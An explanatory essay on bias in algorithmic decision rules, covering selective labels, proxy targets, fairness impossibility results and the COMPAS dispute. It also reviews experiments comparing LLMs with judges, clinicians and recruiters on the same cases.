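The judges whose records trained the New York bail rule made noisy and sometimes systematically mistaken decisions. A rule trained on such records can repeat the faults of the people who made them, as many people expect ("bias in, bias out"). Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that it can also favour the group those people were prejudiced against. The result depends mostly on what developers train the rule to predict and whose records they use.

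### What a rule learns in place of the intended outcome

The variable *S* equals 1 if an earlier decision-maker selected someone, for instance by hiring an applicant or releasing a defendant, and 0 otherwise. A developer usually wants the rule to learn P(*Y*=1|*X*), the chance of the outcome among all people with the recorded facts *X*, but in practice it often learns a different quantity.

A rule often becomes biased because its developer uses past decisions as the target. In hiring, the rule then learns P(*S*=1|*X*), the chance that managers would have picked someone with that record. This target is convenient because every applicant has a recorded decision but only employees have a record of performance. Differences between individual managers average out, but any prejudice they share remains. Bias can also arise when developers count everyone who was not selected as lacking the outcome,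 for example by treating untested patients as healthy. The rule then learns P(*Y*=1 and *S*=1|*X*), the chance of being selected and also having the outcome. Rambachan and Roth prove that with either target, a stronger prejudice against a group makes the rule less favourable to that group.

A proxy label, such as arrest used in place of crime, replaces *Y* with another quantity *Z*, so the rule learns P(*Z*=1|*X*). Suppose 30% of the people in each of two districts commit a crime, and police arrest 60% of the offenders in one district and 40% in the other. The arrest rates are then 18% and 12%, and a rule trained on arrests would treat the first district as 50% riskier than the second. More data would not help, because the rule already predicts arrests correctly. Health systems that use the cost of care as a proxy for illness have the same problem.

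With selective labels, the rule learns P(*Y*=1|*X*, *S*=1), as in the bail example with the gang tattoo. It has no labels for the kinds of people whom nobody ever selects. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide which calls to investigate. If they never investigate some type of call, a rule that predicts whether a child will later go into care has to extrapolate from other types.

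Having little data on a group can cause errors even when every outcome is recorded. A rule that does not distinguish between groups fits an average dominated by the larger one. For example, if 40% of 900 majority applicants with a certain qualification succeed and 60% of 100 minority applicants do, the rule predicts 42% for both. Estimating the minority's rate separately avoids this, but with only 25 minority applicants, the estimate would have a standard error of about ten percentage points.

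Finally, an organisation may delete race or sex from the record. The rule then learns an average over the groups that share the remaining facts. Those facts may reveal much of what was deleted, so a rule trained on a biased target can still reproduce the prejudice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give postcode and age as examples, the latter because Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes a CV-screening algorithm at Amazon that penalised the word "women", as in the captain of a women's crew team.

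Deleting the attribute can also harm the group that the deletion was meant to protect. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an audit of the commercial risk score by the news organisation ProPublica, found that 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who assumes the rating means the same for both sexes will overestimate the women's risk. The company that sold COMPAS also sold a separate test for women, but the county ProPublica studied did not use it.

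### A hiring example

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are able to do the job. Past managers accepted 400 able applicants from group A and 300 from group B, and nobody else. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the record contains only each applicant's group. The rule then learns one percentage for each group, which depends on the target:

| What the rule predicts | Group A | Group B |
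|---|---|---|
| Ability, the intended outcome | 50% | 50% |
| Acceptance by a manager | 40% | 30% |
| Success, with rejected applicants counted as failures | 40% | 30% |
| Success among those hired | 100% | 100% |

A rule trained on acceptance ranks everyone in group A above everyone in group B. If the firm fills 700 places by score, all of them go to group A, whereas the managers gave 300 to group B, so the rule enlarges the managers' bias. It also selects worse employees. Only about 350 of its 700 hires would be able, because the rule lacks whatever information the managers used to recognise ability.

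A rule trained on the later performance of those hired learns that both groups perform equally well once hired, so it does not copy the managers' preference for group A. However, it can't learn to recognise people who are unable to do the job, because the data contain none. It therefore predicts success for all 2,000 applicants and is wrong about half of them. It also can't learn that the managers turned away 100 able people from group A and 200 from group B. The data would be the same whether all or none of the rejected applicants were able, so the able share could be anywhere from 40% to 100% in group A and from 30% to 100% in group B.

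These managers made no bad hires, but if managers make some and hold one group to a higher standard, a rule trained on the performance of the people they hired can favor that group. Suppose that in each group 200 applicants make a strong impression at interview and 90% of them would succeed, 300 make a fair impression and 60% would succeed, and 500 make a weak impression and 20% would succeed. The managers hire the strong and fair applicants from group A but only the strong ones from group B. Of those hired, 72% succeed in group A and 90% in group B. If the training data omit the interview impressions, the rule will prefer group B, although 46% of applicants in each group would succeed. It overestimates the success rates of both groups, and overestimates group B's by more.

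Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal and prove that it occurs whenever the decision-maker is prejudiced, uses relevant facts missing from the record, and determines whose outcomes become known. They illustrated it with more than 350,000 police searches in New York. To imitate different degrees of prejudice, they treated some searches as if they had never happened, and they trained rules without the officers' stated reasons. As the prejudice against Black people grew, a rule trained on what the searches found placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while a rule trained on the decision to search placed more of them there. The prejudice was artificial, and the proof assumes that the outcome is recorded fairly, which would not be true if officers ignored evidence against white people.

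### Cowgill's model of noisy decisions

The managers in the first example never hired an unable applicant. Real managers are less consistent, and *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) shows how this noise can act as a small accidental experiment.

In the model, a screener chooses between two types of candidate for a test or interview. Type 1 candidates pass with probability *p*₁ and Type 0 candidates with a lower probability, *p*₀. The screener earns a reward *r* if the chosen candidate passes, but also gets a private benefit *b* from choosing Type 0, which represents prejudice. A random influence *η*, such as the screener's mood, pushes the choice one way or the other. The screener picks the better candidate, Type 1, when

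*r* · *p*₁ + *η* > *r* · *p*₀ + *b*

Let *q* be the probability that this happens. Stronger prejudice lowers *q*, and more noise raises it towards one half, the most that Cowgill allows. The training data contain a 1 for each candidate who was chosen and passed, and a 0 for everyone else, including those who never had an interview. A rule trained on these data therefore learns *q* · *p*₁ for Type 1 and (1 − *q*) · *p*₀ for Type 0, and it always picks the type with the larger number. It corrects the screener's bias only if

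*q* > *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁)

Suppose Type 1 candidates pass 60% of the time and Type 0 candidates 30%. The rule then favors Type 1 only if *q*, the share of cases in which screeners pick Type 1, exceeds one third. If *q* is 40%, the rule learns values of 24% for Type 1 and 18% for Type 0, so it always picks Type 1 and the pass rate rises from 42% to 60%. If *q* is only 20%, the rule learns 12% and 24%, so it always picks Type 0 and the pass rate falls from 36% to 30%. In that case the rule is more biased than the screeners, who sometimes picked Type 1. With no noise, *q* is zero and the rule copies the screeners exactly.

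The rule needs less noise when the types differ more. If Type 1 candidates passed 33% of the time instead of 60%, *q* would have to exceed 48%, which is close to choosing by coin toss. Even a successful correction is incomplete. In the example with *q* at 40%, the rule rates Type 1 as 1.33 times as good as Type 0, but the true ratio is 2.

Bias in how the firm judges results is harder to overcome. If evaluators discount Type 1's successes by a fraction *δ*, the rule learns *q* · *p*₁ · (1 − *δ*) for Type 1. No amount of noise can correct the bias once *δ* exceeds (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁, which is one half in this example.

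Cowgill's result is consistent with Rambachan and Roth's proof that counting unselected people as failures always passes prejudice on. They show that more prejudice makes such a rule less favourable to the group, whereas Cowgill asks whether the rule still chooses better than the screeners did. Much of the problem in Cowgill's model comes from the zeros given to people who were never interviewed. A developer who kept only the interviewed candidates would learn the correct 60% and 30%, given any noise at all in the screeners' choices. This works because the noise in the model is unrelated to ability. If screeners depart from their habits because they have noticed something relevant, the comparison is no longer a fair experiment.

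Under the model, a rule fits past data best when screeners were consistently prejudiced, which is also when it can correct none of their prejudice. This is a problem for developers, who often judge a rule by that fit. Data labelled by experts may also be a poor choice if the experts are consistent but share a bias. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested the model in the hiring of software engineers. As the model predicts, the strongest gains came from candidates whom recruiters had seldom chosen but had judged inconsistently.

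A firm can also experiment deliberately. Li and colleagues simulated two rules for choosing whom to interview, using applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The conventional rule, trained on which interviewed applicants the company went on to hire, chose those with the highest predicted chance of being hired. It cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 9.4% under the company's recruiters to 4.2%. The second rule chose applicants by the upper end of the range of plausible estimates of that chance, which favours people whose chances are hard to estimate from the data. It raised the share to 24.3%, without any instruction to increase diversity.

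An estimated 32% of the conventional rule's choices would have been hired, compared with 27% for the exploring rule and 10% for the recruiters. Exploring lowered the rate by five percentage points but provided information about neglected applicants. To estimate these rates, the researchers had to assume that applicants rejected for interview were as good as interviewed applicants with similar CVs. This is plausible because the recruiters saw little except the CV, and the applicants chosen by stricter recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. However, both rules were trained to predict the company's own hiring decisions, so any prejudice among its interviewers would remain in both.

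### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Even if a developer avoids all these problems and trains a rule on accurate outcomes for everyone, auditors can still disagree about whether the rule is fair. One common test is whether a score or a warning means the same thing in each group. Another is whether the groups have equal error rates, both the false positive rate (the share of harmless people flagged) and the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders missed).

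These tests conflict when the groups have different base rates. Take two groups of 1,000 defendants, where 500 reoffend in the first and 200 in the second. In each group, the rule flags 70% of the reoffenders, and 70% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, of whom 350 reoffend and 150 do not, so its false positive rate is 150 out of 500, or 30%. In the second it flags 200 people, of whom 140 reoffend and 60 do not, so the rate is 60 out of 800, or 7.5%. To raise the second rate to 30% while flagging the same reoffenders, the rule would have to flag another 180 people who do not reoffend. Then 37% of the people flagged in the second group would reoffend, compared with 70% in the first.

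Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. If *p* is the base rate, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the rule never flags a harmless person.

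Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probability scores. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate *p*. Let *a* be the average score of those who reoffend and *c* that of those who do not. Then *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *c* = *p*, which rearranges to

*c* = *p* · (1 − *a* + *c*)

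Equal treatment by this measure requires *a* and *c* to be the same in both groups. But the equation can hold for two different values of *p* only if both sides are zero, so *c* = 0 and *a* = 1. Everyone who reoffends then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. The proof applies to scores from any source, so replacing the algorithm with a judge's own risk estimates would not avoid the conflict.

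### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, counting a medium or high score as a flag. Among people who did not reoffend, the score had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white ones as low-risk. ProPublica argued that Black defendants who would not have reoffended were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a damaging score, and the calibration of the scores does not reduce that harm to them.

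Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally accurate for both races. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its new name, equivant, says that the right statistics do not support the charge of bias. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected ProPublica's statistics in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, and Chouldechova reports that they found COMPAS well calibrated. ProPublica's own counts partly support this defense, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. A judge needs to know what risk a score represents, and would have to adjust for race if the same score meant different risks for different groups.

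Both sides described the data mostly correctly. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some difference in error rates was unavoidable once a flag predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. According to Chouldechova's formula, white defendants would have had a false positive rate of 27% if their PPV and false negative rate had matched those of Black defendants, whose false positive rate was 45%. Most of the gap therefore follows from the difference in base rates, and a better-designed score with the same PPV and false negative rate would not have removed it.

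Two criticisms of ProPublica's method matter less than they seem. Some critics said its cut-off for a flag was too low, but Chouldechova found large gaps remained with a higher one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data, which had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the base rates and the PPV but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates ProPublica relied on.

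A more serious problem for both sides is that these data count only new arrests as reoffending, so the calibration that Northpointe defended is calibration to arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and some white defendants who were rated low risk and reoffended are not counted as false negatives because they were never arrested. Neither PPV nor error rates can reveal this, because both use arrest as a proxy for reoffending.

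The mathematics also doesn't settle which measure matters more. There is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both. Someone who thinks fairness means treating people of equal risk alike can accept unequal error rates, while someone concerned with how the burden of mistakes falls on innocent people may not. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) similarly concludes that adjusting the algorithm leaves difficult choices between the people affected.

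### What each remedy gives up

When the target is a past decision or a poor proxy, changing it deals with the cause most directly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more trust in outcomes such as missed court dates, which depend less on how heavily an area is policed. Changing the target usually leaves less data or narrows the question. A firm that switches from predicting acceptance to predicting job performance loses every rejected applicant from its data, and a court that predicts missed hearings learns nothing about violence. Firms may also lack a motive to switch. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) presents a model in which a firm surrounded by enough discrimination does better on average with a rule that copies the prejudice than with one that reverses it.

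De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a partial substitute for missing outcomes. When experts almost never select a certain kind of case, the developer treats their judgment as the outcome. In a test on the Allegheny data with partly artificial labels, a rule trained only on investigated calls did badly on calls that staff would confidently have dismissed. The failure showed up only when the researchers included such calls in the test. However, the method assumes that experts who agree are right, so if they agree because they share a prejudice, it adds that prejudice to the data.

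Reweighting keeps the recorded outcomes but counts some people more than others. If managers hired one in four applicants with a certain record, each person hired counts four times, to stand in for the three who were rejected. Reweighting works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of being hired and the managers used no relevant facts missing from the record. The hiring example fails the second condition. Each of the 400 people hired from group A would count 2.5 times, and each of the 300 from group B would count 3.33 times. The reweighted data would contain 1,000 able people in each group, and the rule would still predict that everyone can do the job. Large weights also make estimates noisier, because a few people represent many.

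Developers can instead add a constraint during training, such as equal error rates for both groups, and accept some loss of accuracy. This doesn't correct for biased labels, because errors are measured against those labels. A rule that perfectly copied the managers in the hiring example would make no errors when measured against their decisions, so it would satisfy the constraint. It would still reject 20% of the able people in group A and 40% of those in group B. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2023), in *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints*, add that people usually make the final choice from the rule's shortlist, so a constraint on the shortlist doesn't determine who gets the job.

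The remaining option is to keep the trained rule unchanged and adjust its output, usually with a different threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared this with newer methods in thousands of tests on several datasets. Adjusting the most accurate model gave a trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates at least as good as that of any other method they could test. They attribute many earlier claims of improvement to unfair comparisons, in which the methods started from different models or equalised the error rates to different degrees.

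With group thresholds, two people with the same estimated risk can get different decisions because of their group. The adjustment may not favour the group that people expect. In an example from Wheeler's *Balancing False Positives*, a false positive rate of 30% for both races requires a cut-off of 25.6% risk for white people and 22% for Black people. A Black person with a 24% risk would be flagged as high-risk, but a white person with the same risk would not. The organisation must also know each person's group and use it openly. Li and colleagues note that interview quotas by race or sex often face legal challenges, and their exploring rule chose better applicants than a conventional rule with such quotas. Thresholds also depend on the base rates and scores in the data used to set them, so thresholds that equalise error rates at one site may not do so at another.

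## Experiments that put the same case to language models and professionals

A conventional decision rule uses a fixed list of facts, so an auditor knows what can affect its score. A large language model can read a whole case file, and anything in the file may affect its answer, including a patient's housing or the order in which a lawyer presents the evidence. As in the experiments on judges, researchers look for such effects by changing one detail that should not matter and counting how often the decision changes.

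When a model's decision changes between versions of a case, professionals might make the same mistake, the mistake might be specific to the model, or the model might answer inconsistently even when the case stays the same. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to give professionals the same cases and run the model repeatedly on each version, but few studies do both.

### How the experiments work

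*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tests Chinese LLMs using a typical design. The researchers took 19 clinical cases and varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, with two values for each. This made 2⁵ = 32 versions of every case, all with the same symptoms. They ran each version 25 times so they could compare how often each group received a recommendation.

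Because the versions are otherwise identical, a difference in those rates that is too large to be chance must come from the changed detail. Hospital records seldom allow that conclusion, since rich and poor patients also differ in their health. A doctor who read the same case twice with a different income would notice the change, so researchers usually show each person one version and compare groups. A model retains nothing between separate runs and can answer every version thousands of times, so estimates for models are much more precise than estimates for people.

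These experiments can establish a cause, but they do not show which of the two decisions was right. They also depend on the researchers' judgment about which details should not affect the decision. Race is irrelevant to most bowel complaints, but homelessness may be a good reason to ask about a patient's mental health. The cases are short and often invented, wrong answers harm nobody, and the experiments leave out any review by a doctor before a patient acts on the model's advice.

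### Two legal questions for federal judges and GPT

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal came from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The materials portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or conflicted with it, making four versions. Comparing the two sympathetic versions with the two unsympathetic ones gives an estimate of the effect of sympathy.

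The portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which responded strongly to precedent, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, without success. The judges' result is less certain than the model's. If half of the 31 judges saw each portrayal, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, so only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

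In a second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, the same researchers gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, a question that 61 federal judges had answered in Spamann and Klerman's *Law matters less than we thought* (2023). The participant sits as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs a claim about a car accident. Under one approach, a firm rule selects the law of the place where the injury happened. Under the other, a more flexible standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also from 2025, gave the legally correct answer 100% of the time. The judges did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between the two states.

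Posner doubts that this makes a model the better judge. The experiment counts every departure from the law as an error, but a flexible standard gives judges discretion, and a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be avoiding an unjust result. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner attributes the models' rigidity to learning from published opinions, which give the formal reasons for a decision and leave out much of what influenced the judge.

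This defence of the judges fits the war crimes appeal better than the car accident case, where the judges also made errors under the firm rule, which left them little discretion. If compassion had led them away from the law, we would expect them to have favoured the more sympathetic party. Spamann and Klerman found no such tendency, though they did find some bias towards plaintiffs. They also found that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to decide by the place of injury, as the firm rule requires, which looks more like habit than a considered search for justice.

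The perfect score is also weaker evidence about hard cases than it seems. The question has a textbook answer, and the models learned from textbooks and judicial opinions. Their training data may even have included the experimental materials, since both original experiments predate the models. Judges spend most of their time on disputes that have no textbook answer.

GPT-4o, though indifferent to sympathy, is still affected by other irrelevant influences. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used simplified criminal cases from earlier research on people. It varied whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first, and whether the participant had to judge guilt partway through. The order of the evidence clearly affected GPT-4o's judgments, as it does those of people, including professional judges. Asking for an intermediate judgment also affected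 them, but in a different pattern from the one seen in people. The effects were similar but weaker in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Instructions written to reduce the biases helped little and inconsistently.

### Patients' backgrounds and medical advice

Omar, Soffer and colleagues' *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025) reports the largest medical experiment of this kind. Mount Sinai, the hospital system where most of the team works, describes the design in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Nine models, including GPT-4o, answered questions about 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds. They produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six for every combination of model, case and background.

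The models were more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for high-income patients, and more likely to advise against any further tests for low-income patients. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, they also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health evaluation more often when the file described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Mount Sinai's summary describes the changes as occasional, but UCSF CODEX's describes them as frequent. With 1.7 million answers, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so the size of each effect matters more than whether it was detected.

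Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports one of the largest effects, in which models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than their cases required. The models may have recommended too many assessments for everybody, so this ratio may reflect both a disparity between groups and an error common to all of them.

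*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) measured only the disparity. Ten models answered four questions about 100 invented patients with bowel complaints, in 34 versions each, and the study compared each version with a control that gave no background. The clearest differences were again in mental health referrals. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for a homeless Black patient as for the control, 1.50 for a Black transgender woman and 1.49 for a patient with a low income. The corresponding ratios of probabilities are smaller. If the models referred 20% of control patients, for example, they would have referred 29% of homeless Black patients.

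Even a well-measured disparity of this kind could reflect either bias or sound clinical judgment. Homelessness and unemployment can accompany mental illness, so a careful doctor might also refer more of these patients. A higher rate is much harder to justify for transgender patients who came about their bowels. Levartovsky and colleagues had no doctors answer the 34 versions, so their results do not show whether the models were more or less biased than a gastroenterologist. An LLM wrote the cases, although two senior specialists checked them. Omar and colleagues compared the models with doctors' views of what the cases needed, but did not test whether the doctors' own answers would change with the patient's background.

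Reviews of this literature probably overstate how consistent the findings are. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) examined 24 studies from before August 2024 and counted 22 that found bias. They warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published. Their summary table also describes four of the 24 as finding no significant bias or only minimal bias, so 22 is a generous count. One of those four, by Ito and colleagues, is among the few that compared a model with physicians, and it found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups.

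Instructions can reduce these disparities, at least partly. UCSF CODEX reports that prompts reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in the emergency experiment.

### Clinicians and newer models on the same disability cases

Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders Assessment*, gave the same cases to seven language models and 35 Polish clinicians (18 physicians and 17 psychologists). Five of the models date from 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6-27B), and two are older (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick). The cases described people with conditions such as autism, ADHD or dyslexia. For each case, the models and clinicians rated how well the person functioned, then judged whether the person needed constant or long-term care because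 of a very limited ability to live independently. Disability boards in Poland have to decide the same question, and a yes can give a family substantial benefits.

The researchers tried two manipulations. In one, they either spread a child's difficulties evenly through the description or put most of them at the beginning, to see whether early information would anchor the judgment. In the other, they attached a photograph of the same sort of patient looking either content or distressed. Neither manipulation had a significant effect on the clinicians or the models. This is weak evidence that either group is immune to such influences, because the samples were small and, as Wodziński and colleagues acknowledge, the changes may have been too subtle for anyone to respond to.

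Physicians and psychologists rated the patients' functioning about equally, but psychologists granted support in 5.35 cases on average, physicians in 3.67 and the models in 3.57. In interviews, most physicians defined "basic life needs" as activities such as eating, dressing and moving around, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. The models' definitions mostly resembled the physicians'. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed communication as a need, but did not grant support more often as a result.

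Here the models appear to define a legal term the same way a professional group does. An experiment that swaps one irrelevant detail cannot detect this sort of bias, because the models apply the narrow definition to every version of the case. It is a bias only if the law intends a broader definition. If a board used such a model as a second opinion on a physician's assessment, agreement between the two would add little reassurance.

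Neither the clinicians' nor the models' ratings of functioning were significantly related to their decisions on support. Wodziński and colleagues interpret this as inconsistency, since people who function worse should presumably get more help. However, they compared the ratings with the total number of times support was granted, which can miss a connection within individual cases. The models also scored far higher than the clinicians on a questionnaire about willingness to admit error, averaging 41 against 29. Higher scores did not go with more consistent decisions in either group, so a model's modest tone is no evidence that its judgment is reliable.

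### Sex, ethnicity and scores in hiring

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 LLMs to choose which of two people should get something desirable, such as a promotion, a university place or a loan, or something undesirable, such as a layoff or an eviction. The two people differed in sex and in relevant qualifications. Rozado swapped the sexes and asked again, so each profile appeared once as a man's and once as a woman's. A model that chose only on qualifications would pick the same profile both times, and so would choose men and women equally often.

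Most models picked women slightly more often for the desirable outcomes and treated the sexes about equally for the undesirable ones. When Rozado removed the field stating the person's sex, the gap shrank but did not disappear, probably because the names still revealed it. Ethnicity had even less effect. Most models showed no significant preference, and when Rozado pooled all their decisions, he found a very slight one that disappeared once he removed the ethnicity field.

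Knowledge at Wharton describes a similar experiment on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, in which researchers changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. The models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher. The researchers also tried the adverse impact ratio, a standard measure that compares the selection rates of two groups, but the results were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Changing only the names and pronouns in the same application is a more sensitive test because it keeps qualifications identical across groups.

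Neither experiment included recruiters who judged the same files, so neither shows that the models are fairer than people. The tests can also miss disadvantages that do not depend on a name. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had LLMs score interviews with 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers, and the LLMs consistently gave the Indian transcripts lower scores. The two groups gave different answers, so the gap may partly reflect the quality of the interviews. But if the models marked down Indian ways of speaking English, swapping the name on a transcript would not reveal it.

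Language models' scores can also be coarse and inconsistent, which affects every candidate. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) covers 4,600 ratings of interview answers by nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, including GPT-5.4. The models were supposed to use a five-point scale, but their scores had a normalized entropy of only 0.44, where 1 means that a rater uses all five points equally often and 0 means that every score is the same. The ratings therefore distinguished candidates about as finely as a scale with two equally common grades (5^0.44 ≈ 2.03). The models' scores also varied when they rated the same answer again. An employer who ranks applicants by small differences in such scores is partly ranking them by chance.

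People also score within a narrow range. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) summarises a large body of research in which managers' ratings cluster near the middle of the scale and are often too lenient. Only a comparison on the same interviews could show whether models or people use the scale better.

### Stereotypes that form during the task

All of these experiments test for biases that a model already has when it is given a case. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can develop a bias during a task. It uses a game adapted from psychology, in which the player acts as a hiring consultant for 40 rounds and fills jobs such as doctor, lawyer, child-care worker and janitor with candidates from four fictional ethnic groups. After each choice, the player learns whether the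 candidate succeeded. The player does not know that the groups are equally good at every job.

A player who learns too quickly from the first few results can end up with a firm stereotype. Suppose every candidate has an even chance of success as a doctor, but the first candidate from group A fails and the first from group B succeeds. A player who always picks the group with the best record will choose group B again. Later failures will lower group B's success rate, but never to zero, while group A's record will stay at no successes in one attempt. The player therefore never picks group A again and never learns that the two groups are equally likely to succeed. This is the selective labels problem again, except that the player's own choices now create the gap in the data as the task goes on.

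People showed this bias too, but less strongly than the models. In the study's first version, human players scored 0.84 on an index of how strongly the jobs became divided by group. The models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 1.83. The bias cannot come from prejudice in the training data, because the groups do not exist.

Most of the remedies that Wu and colleagues tried, including telling the models to be fair, had little effect. Explicitly rewarding exploration worked reliably, for example with a bonus for hiring from a wider range of groups. The exploring rule that Li and colleagues simulated for choosing whom to interview relied on the same idea.

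Stereotypes are unusually tempting in the game because the player knows only each candidate's ethnic group. *AI Hiring Bias Is Worse Than We Thought*, in the newsletter lipgloss2llms, describes a follow-up in which models assigned people to Canadian cities. The models sorted people by ethnicity much less when given each person's age, education and work history, but details about hair colour or tattoos did not reduce the sorting. Real applications contain plenty of relevant information, so the effect may be smaller in practice. An employer can also avoid it by giving the model each application in a separate session, without its earlier decisions.

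### List order and self-written résumés

The largest effect in Rozado's experiments came from the order of the candidates, not their sex or ethnicity. When the outcome was desirable, most models tended to choose the candidate listed first in the prompt. An employer who lists applicants alphabetically would then unintentionally give an advantage to people whose names start with A. In an audit whose test files always list the woman first, the same effect will look like a preference for women. Presenting each pair in both orders removes this distortion. It also shows the employer when the model has no stable preference between two candidates, because its choice changes with the order.

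The order of evidence affects human judges too, and Rozado did not test any recruiters. The evidence therefore does not support the claim, common in writing on LLMs, that people lack this bias. The format of the question also matters. In an earlier study that Rozado cites, models favoured women when comparing two résumés but rated men and women about equally when assessing each résumé separately.

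Language models' preference for their own writing has no obvious human counterpart. Recruiters may also like a familiar style, but they have not written thousands of the applications they assess. Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* summarises an experiment in which researchers gave models a choice between résumés of equal quality from different writers. The models consistently favoured the résumés they had written, with a measured bias of 67% to 82% in the major models. In simulations of 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their résumé with the same model that the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. If an equally qualified applicant had a 20% chance, theirs would be between about 25% and 32%.

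### Variation across wordings and models

*Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that a model's legal interpretation depends on how the question is phrased. This challenges a claim often made by people who think LLMs could interpret contracts or statutes. They argue that LLMs need only be good enough, because they would be cheaper and more consistent than courts. According to the paper's title, the models are also out of step with human judgments.

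*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) responds by reanalyzing data from Choi, another critic of AI interpretation, who had put 2,000 rephrasings of each of five legal questions to GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. On two of the questions, the verdict flipped in at most 1.8% and 3.0% of the rephrasings, and on a third in 2% to 9%. On the other two, it flipped in 28% to 52% and 31% to 47%, which is close to a coin toss. All five questions came from the most contested kind of appellate litigation, so verdicts on ordinary questions are probably more stable on average. However, a lawyer who asks a question only once cannot tell whether the verdict is stable, which asking it in several wordings would reveal.

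In the same data, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average answer of all respondents. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away, Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 24.1. By this measure, asking a model is about as good a guide to public opinion as asking one random person. However, a model used by many courts or companies would repeat the same deviation every time, whereas deviations vary from person to person.

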